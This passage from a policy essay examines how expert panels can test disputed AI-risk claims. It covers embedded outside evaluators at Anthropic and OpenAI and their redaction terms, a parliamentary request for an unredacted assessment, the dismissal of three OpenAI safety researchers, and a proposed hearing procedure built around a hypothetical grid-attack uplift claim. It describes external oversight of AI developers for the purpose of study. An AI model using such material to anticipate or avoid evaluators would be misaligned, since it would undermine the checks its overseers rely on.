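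The study had only 22 volunteers, most of them selected for having strong or well-tested views, so we can't infer from it how ministers or ordinary scientists would react. The question it gave opponents was also one of the hardest available. The substation dispute is much narrower, and new logs could settle parts of it, so there is more reason to expect people to change their views there.

### When one side holds the data

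Everyone in the institute's study could read the same public research, and parties to an Australian lawsuit can usually make each other hand over relevant documents, but an AI company's opponents can't make it do the same. If the company's engineer says, "The full logs show that the volunteers had hints," the critic can only reply that she hasn't seen the logs. Sitting beside him makes her look worse informed than if they had testified on different days.

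Outside evaluators are the main attempt to fix this. They examine a company's systems and report what they find, so that a panel doesn't have to choose between the company and people who haven't seen those systems. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company wrote that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR staff have company equipment and office space.

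OpenAI followed with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their terms differ a good deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its agreement in unusual detail, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's rules on publication.

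| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and staff | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | A handful of models, at least one unreleased, and selected internal tests | Selected models, training records and researchers |
| What the company can keep out of print | Information in narrow categories set beforehand | Non-public information, and every result on unreleased models | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
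| What the assessor can still tell readers | Whether it thinks the redactions are justified | Which requests for access OpenAI refused | How the redactions limit its conclusions |

The ban on Transluce publishing results about unreleased models matters most to a government, because a company's most capable system is often unreleased. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to any public body. Transluce takes no payment for the work, so it has one less reason to soften its findings.

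Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If the engineer still worked at OpenAI and mentioned over lunch that the test had gone badly, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm her account before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could at least report that.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access is narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships,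 and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

An evaluator's access is not much use to a panel if the evaluator can't share what it learned. In the November 2026 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR studied how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which sounds broader than the narrow categories in its October announcement.

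Earlier reviews went better. In 2025 METR compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage and judged the redactions justified on balance. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from a few cases it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR also acknowledged in that report that its need to stay on good terms with the companies affected the process. Across the three assessments, redactions were heaviest where the evidence concerned how fast a company is improving its models, which is the information most valuable to competitors and most relevant to governments. This pattern may not mean much, since it comes from only three assessments on different subjects.

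METR's work still shows how useful a critic with access can be. In May 2026 it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its argument. METR then wrote an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is close to an Australian joint statement, with one point agreed and one disputed.

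Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, then asked Anthropic for the unredacted November assessment. On 4 December White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused. She wrote that METR had found Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. She added that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and that the company broadly agreed. She also accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish something, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

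Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic may fear a leak, but it could let members read the document in a supervised room. Its refusal leaves the committee relying on METR's probably reliable account of evidence that METR and Anthropic researchers both found hard to interpret. Access is voluntary in any case. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

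### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators and panels also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported both sides' accounts of the dismissals.

OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave few specifics. The company had also referred to a pattern of misconduct in a statement to CBS News for *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

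Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him the problem was how he had done it. In a joint letter, the three fired employees wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

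Both accounts could be partly right, since someone can break a disclosure rule while doing useful safety work. Outsiders can't weigh them without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed, and both sides gain from being believed. But an OpenAI employee may become more careful about answering an evaluator's questions without knowing who is right. A convener who wants candid testimony therefore needs to give employees a confidential way to reach the panel without going through the company, and legal protection against retaliation.

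### One claim through a combined procedure

If an agency asks a panel of thirteen to examine the engineer's warning that "this model could help an amateur attack a power grid", it could combine the best parts of these formats.

The clerk starts by asking the engineer and someone from the company to write down the claim in a form they both consider testable. They might split it into one claim that the model helps amateurs get into the undefended replica and another that it would help them get into a working substation. Both then write down how likely they think each claim is and what result would change their minds.

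Both sides then hand over their evidence. The company supplies the logs of every attempt, including any it left out of its summary. The engineer states who pays her, whether she still owns shares in the company and what she has seen herself. Every panel member reads the same file, if necessary in a supervised room. If the company withholds any of this, the panel publishes what it asked for and which of the panel's findings the missing evidence affects.

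The logs matter because the headline result doesn't show how the test was run. Perhaps five volunteers had the model and five didn't, and all three who got in had it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would put all three in that group one time in twelve. Or perhaps all ten tried first without the model and then with it, in which case the three may have succeeded because they had already practised. The company's engineer would raise both points. The former employee could reply that a bigger test would settle whether the result was due to chance. If 12 of 20 people with the model got in and none of 20 without it did, chance alone would put all 12 in the model group only about once in 44,000 times.

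The rival experts then write a joint statement. The chair takes them through their disagreements in the same session, alternating who answers first. Each can question the other, and an evaluator from a group like METR who has seen the systems can correct them both. If one expert is a far more polished speaker, the chair can ask for written answers before anyone talks.

After the witnesses leave, the panel votes on each claim separately, with all members voting at once. The vote could be eleven to two on the first claim and five to eight on the second. The panel publishes each member's name, vote and reasons, along with a short reply from each witness. Secret ballots would protect members who hope to work for the company, but would prevent outsiders from comparing members' votes with their financial ties, as researchers have done with drug committees.

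The table shows where people have tried each step and how good the evidence is.

| Step | Where people have tried it | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals agree on a checkable claim | Forecasting Research Institute's study; planned for the science court | Clarified the dispute, but barely changed forecasts |
| Everyone sees the same evidence | Drug committees; Australian courts; in part, METR at Anthropic | No controlled comparison |
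| Joint written statement | Australian courts; English pilot | Favourable opinions of judges, lawyers and experts |
| Joint questioning | The same courts | The same opinions; no test of accuracy |
| Simultaneous vote | US drug committees | Before-and-after comparison: fewer unanimous votes and broader discussion |
| Published dissent | Drug committees; Belgium's citizen panel | No measure of its effect on decisions |
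| All the steps together, on AI | Nowhere | None |

The procedure would be too slow for an emergency, and a small agency couldn't run it for every claim, but it is cheap enough to test. An agency could take a dozen technical claims about AI from 2023 whose answers are now known and recruit panelists who don't know the answers. It could randomly assign some panels to question the rival experts together and others to hear them separately, then compare how often each kind of panel believed the right expert.
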